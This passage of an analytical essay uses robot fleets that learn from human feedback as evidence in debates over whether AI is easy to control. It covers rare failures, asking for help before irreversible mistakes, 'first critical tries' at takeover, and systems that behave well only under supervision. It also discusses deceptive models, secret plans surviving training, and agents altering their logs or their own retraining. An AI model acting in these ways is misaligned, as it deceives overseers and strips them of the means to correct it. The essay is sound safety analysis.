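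Pope is more cautious about AI systems that refine their own training data, because repeated rounds could move a system away from what people value. A fleet in the last stage of Collective Experience Learning does something similar on a small scale, since its robots copy only one another. The operators' marks stop the policy from drifting in anything they cover, but hesitations, needless movements and spilled tea can spread if the marks don't cover them.

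### Learning from something that seldom happens

Training a robot out of a mistake usually takes many examples of it. Physical Intelligence could correct its robot's collar mistake because people laid the same shirt in the same awkward position hundreds of times. If left to chance, a one-in-10,000 fault would occur about seven times in a week.

FERT, the algorithm in Collective Experience Learning, is poorly suited to rare failures because the training boost that follows one failure shrinks with each later one. If each of the 96-robot fleet's roughly 24 failures an hour triggered an update, only about 5% of a failure's boost would remain an hour later. A dangerous failure that happens once a month would get no larger a boost than a dropped cable.

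Teams can get around the shortage of real failures by staging them, as Google's waste-sorting team did in its robot classrooms. A team could practise with a tilted kettle full of cold water or a dummy in the walkway. The method works for any failure that someone has thought of or already seen.

A person can also learn from a single failure. An engineer who reads its log may find the cause and write a rule to prevent it from happening again. OOPSIERECOVER partly automates this by turning a person's complaint into a rule. For rare and serious failures, accident investigation may therefore be the most effective form of feedback.

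### Asking for help before an irreversible mistake

Standard online learning allows a system to try everything and remember what went badly. This fails when some mistakes are permanent. If one of two unlabelled buttons destroys the robot, a robot that learns only by pressing them cannot safely find out which one.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell study this problem in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024). The payoff of each decision is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the learner tries to maximise the product of the payoffs, which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. Even small risks lower this product substantially over long periods. If each episode carried a one-in-10-million chance of catastrophe, the 96-robot fleet would have about a 30% chance of at least one catastrophe in a year of daily running.

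The learner may also ask a mentor what to do. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, any algorithm either keeps asking at a constant rate forever or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But when the mentor's behavior is simple enough to learn by ordinary online learning, their algorithm asks less and less often, and its performance approaches the mentor's. The learner must be able to apply what it learned in one situation to similar ones, and it asks when the current situation is too different from those in which the mentor has already approved the action it is considering. A later paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the result to settings in which an action changes the situations that follow.

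This supports a modified version of the optimist argument, in which the system avoids the fatal mistake by asking for help, without having to make the mistake first. Several robot methods already ask for help, including ThriftyDAgger and TimelyDAgger.

However, the theorem's assumptions are hard to meet on a real robot. The mentor has to answer before anything irreversible happens, which is impossible once a glass is falling. The robot also has to judge reliably which situations are alike. It may treat a table on a white floor as different from one on a dark floor, or treat a walkway with a child half hidden behind a box as if it were empty. The second error is the dangerous one, because the robot would not ask for help. TimelyDAgger also tunes its alarm partly by learning from calls for help that came too late, which the theorem is meant to avoid.

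### First critical tries

Critics of this argument focus on failures that nobody would survive to learn from. In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that scientists usually get to watch their first theories fail and then revise them. Even Newton's mechanics, after an enormous number of successful tests, turned out to be wrong at high energies. A theory of an AI system's behavior, developed while the system is too weak to overpower anyone, would get its first real test once the system is strong enough to do so. If the theory is wrong, Soares says, people do not get to "retrain, and try again". A friend whose comments he endorses adds that nobody can train an AI system not to destroy the world by showing it examples of its having done so, because the first example would itself be the catastrophe.

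Joe Carlsmith's essay *On "First Critical Tries" in AI Alignment* (2024) defines the first critical try, roughly, as the first time that AI systems could take over if they chose to. People will have had many earlier chances to study failures, so it is misleading to say that they get only one attempt at alignment, but they cannot learn from a failure on the critical try. Carlsmith also notes that people could try to avoid putting AI systems in that position at all.

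Pope answered Soares in the comments on the *Quick takes*. He expects human values to be easy for an AI system to learn, so on any natural path of improvement the system would become aligned before it could destroy civilisation. Belrose would reply that gradual progress provides many non-critical tries first, and Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that institutions will not give so much power to an untested system. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's reply in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which argues against the ideas that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control AI systems safely without aligning them.

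Evidence from robots cannot settle whether feedback corrects failures before they become dangerous. It does show that the results depend heavily on which attempt is measured, since a robot's first attempt at a new site often fails even after hundreds of successes at the old one. If that pattern held for more powerful systems, a long record of safe behaviour while they had less power would be weaker evidence of safety than it looks. A robot arm's worst failure is a death or a fire, which is irreversible for the victims but leaves the developers able to learn from it.

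### A system that keeps learning

Byrnes has two main objections to Pope and Belrose. The first, which would stand even if they were right about the technology, is that some people will not use a safe method, because of competition or carelessness, or because they want an AI system that pursues a goal single-mindedly. The equivalent among robot makers would be a company that skips the supervised trial to deliver a week earlier.

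His other objection concerns the type of system. He finds many of their arguments plausible for large language models like those of 2023, which did not change their weights as they worked. But he expects the most powerful AI to learn continuously, as people do. That would make the experiments that Pope and Belrose rely on much less useful, because the results would describe the system as it was before it learned something new.

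Robots that learn on the job already have this property. HIL-SERL and LWD update their policies as the robots work. Like the systems Byrnes has in mind, they train a critic, though they lack the planning he also expects. Belrose has answered that developers can include the learning in the test, by letting a system learn for a while in several environments and checking what it becomes. Robot teams could run the whole training process at a few test sites and see how often the result is unsafe. This would be expensive, and each test would cover only the kinds of experience those sites provide.

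### Thinner human feedback

The friend Soares quotes also worries that human feedback will become sparser once AI systems make large plans instead of taking small steps that people can judge. Soares calls this "fairly true" and adds that feedback ties a system's motives less closely to what people wanted as it gets more abstract.

Robot learning is already moving toward coarser human feedback, from HIL-SERL's corrections of single movements to Collective Experience Learning's one mark per episode. A typical episode lasts 3.2 minutes and contains about 5,760 actions, so one human judgement has to cover all of them.

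The fleet still became much better at packing phones. Limited feedback seems to be enough when the outcome is easy to judge, and anyone can see whether the phone is in the box. It would be much less informative if the outcome took years to appear, or if the harm lay in how the robot achieved it. A person who corrects each movement sees the arm pass too close to a colleague's face, but a person who only marks the finished box may have been looking at another robot when that happened.

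### Good behaviour only under supervision

Feedback can correct only failures that occur when someone is there to record them. If a fault occurs in one in 10,000 episodes when a robot works alone, but never when a person supervises it, then 300,000 flawless supervised episodes provide no information about the fault.

Robots can have such faults without any intention to deceive. Supervisors change what a robot encounters. They pick up dropped objects before anyone trips, and shoppers keep their distance from a machine with an engineer standing beside it. In the Sirius experiments, the person and the robot together completed every task, including those that the robot alone would have failed. A supervised record therefore overstates how well the robot will do alone. A company can check this by recording some unsupervised hours where failures would do little harm.

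Alignment researchers worry about a capable system that behaves well because it is being watched. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading AI models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, but they regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can address by examining a model's internals and using AI to help detect it. Pope and Belrose argue that gradient descent leaves little room for secret plans, because training would tend to reuse the circuitry behind such a plan for something that improves the training score more.

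Byrnes objects that people can harbour a secret desire for years without their brains erasing it. He suspects that the learning that shapes desires in brains, and in AI systems trained with a critic, is cruder than gradient descent. A simpler difficulty is that training acts on what affects the score. If a plan would change behaviour only in situations that never occur in training, its only drawback during training is the capacity it takes up. How strongly training removes a plan with so small a drawback is an empirical question. The robot studies show no sign of a policy that plans around its own tests, so they provide no evidence on either side.

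### From robot arms to other AI systems

Some of the robots' difficulties should be smaller for AI systems that work only with software. A team can run millions of test cases in a day without wearing out a joint or paying anyone to reset a table. The test environment can be an exact copy of the real one, which no robot laboratory can manage, and complete logs are easy to keep. If feedback can correct frequent failures in physical robots, it should usually be able to correct them in a chatbot.

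Other differences make the robot evidence look too favourable. An arm takes minutes to finish an episode, whereas a software agent can take thousands of actions in that time and run in as many copies as there are computers. Far more decisions therefore happen during a delay of the same number of days, which raises both k and the number of repeats before a fix. A fence can limit the damage an arm does, but a system with access to email, bank accounts and other people's computers is harder to contain.

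Christiano's assumption also requires that the system cannot interfere with its own retraining. A shirt-folding arm meets that requirement almost automatically, because its policy outputs only movements and the training runs elsewhere. An agent that writes and runs code may work on the same kind of computers that store its logs and train its successor, so its developers would have to show that it cannot alter the logs or the training.

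The two sides also tend to have different systems in mind. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, another reply to Pope and Belrose, considers only superintelligent systems powerful enough to kill everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor are writing about products that organisations adopt step by step. A fleet of warehouse robots belongs with these products, so its record is direct evidence about their argument. It is relevant to the argument about superintelligence only through premises the two cases share, such as how quickly people notice a new kind of failure and whether they then stop the system.
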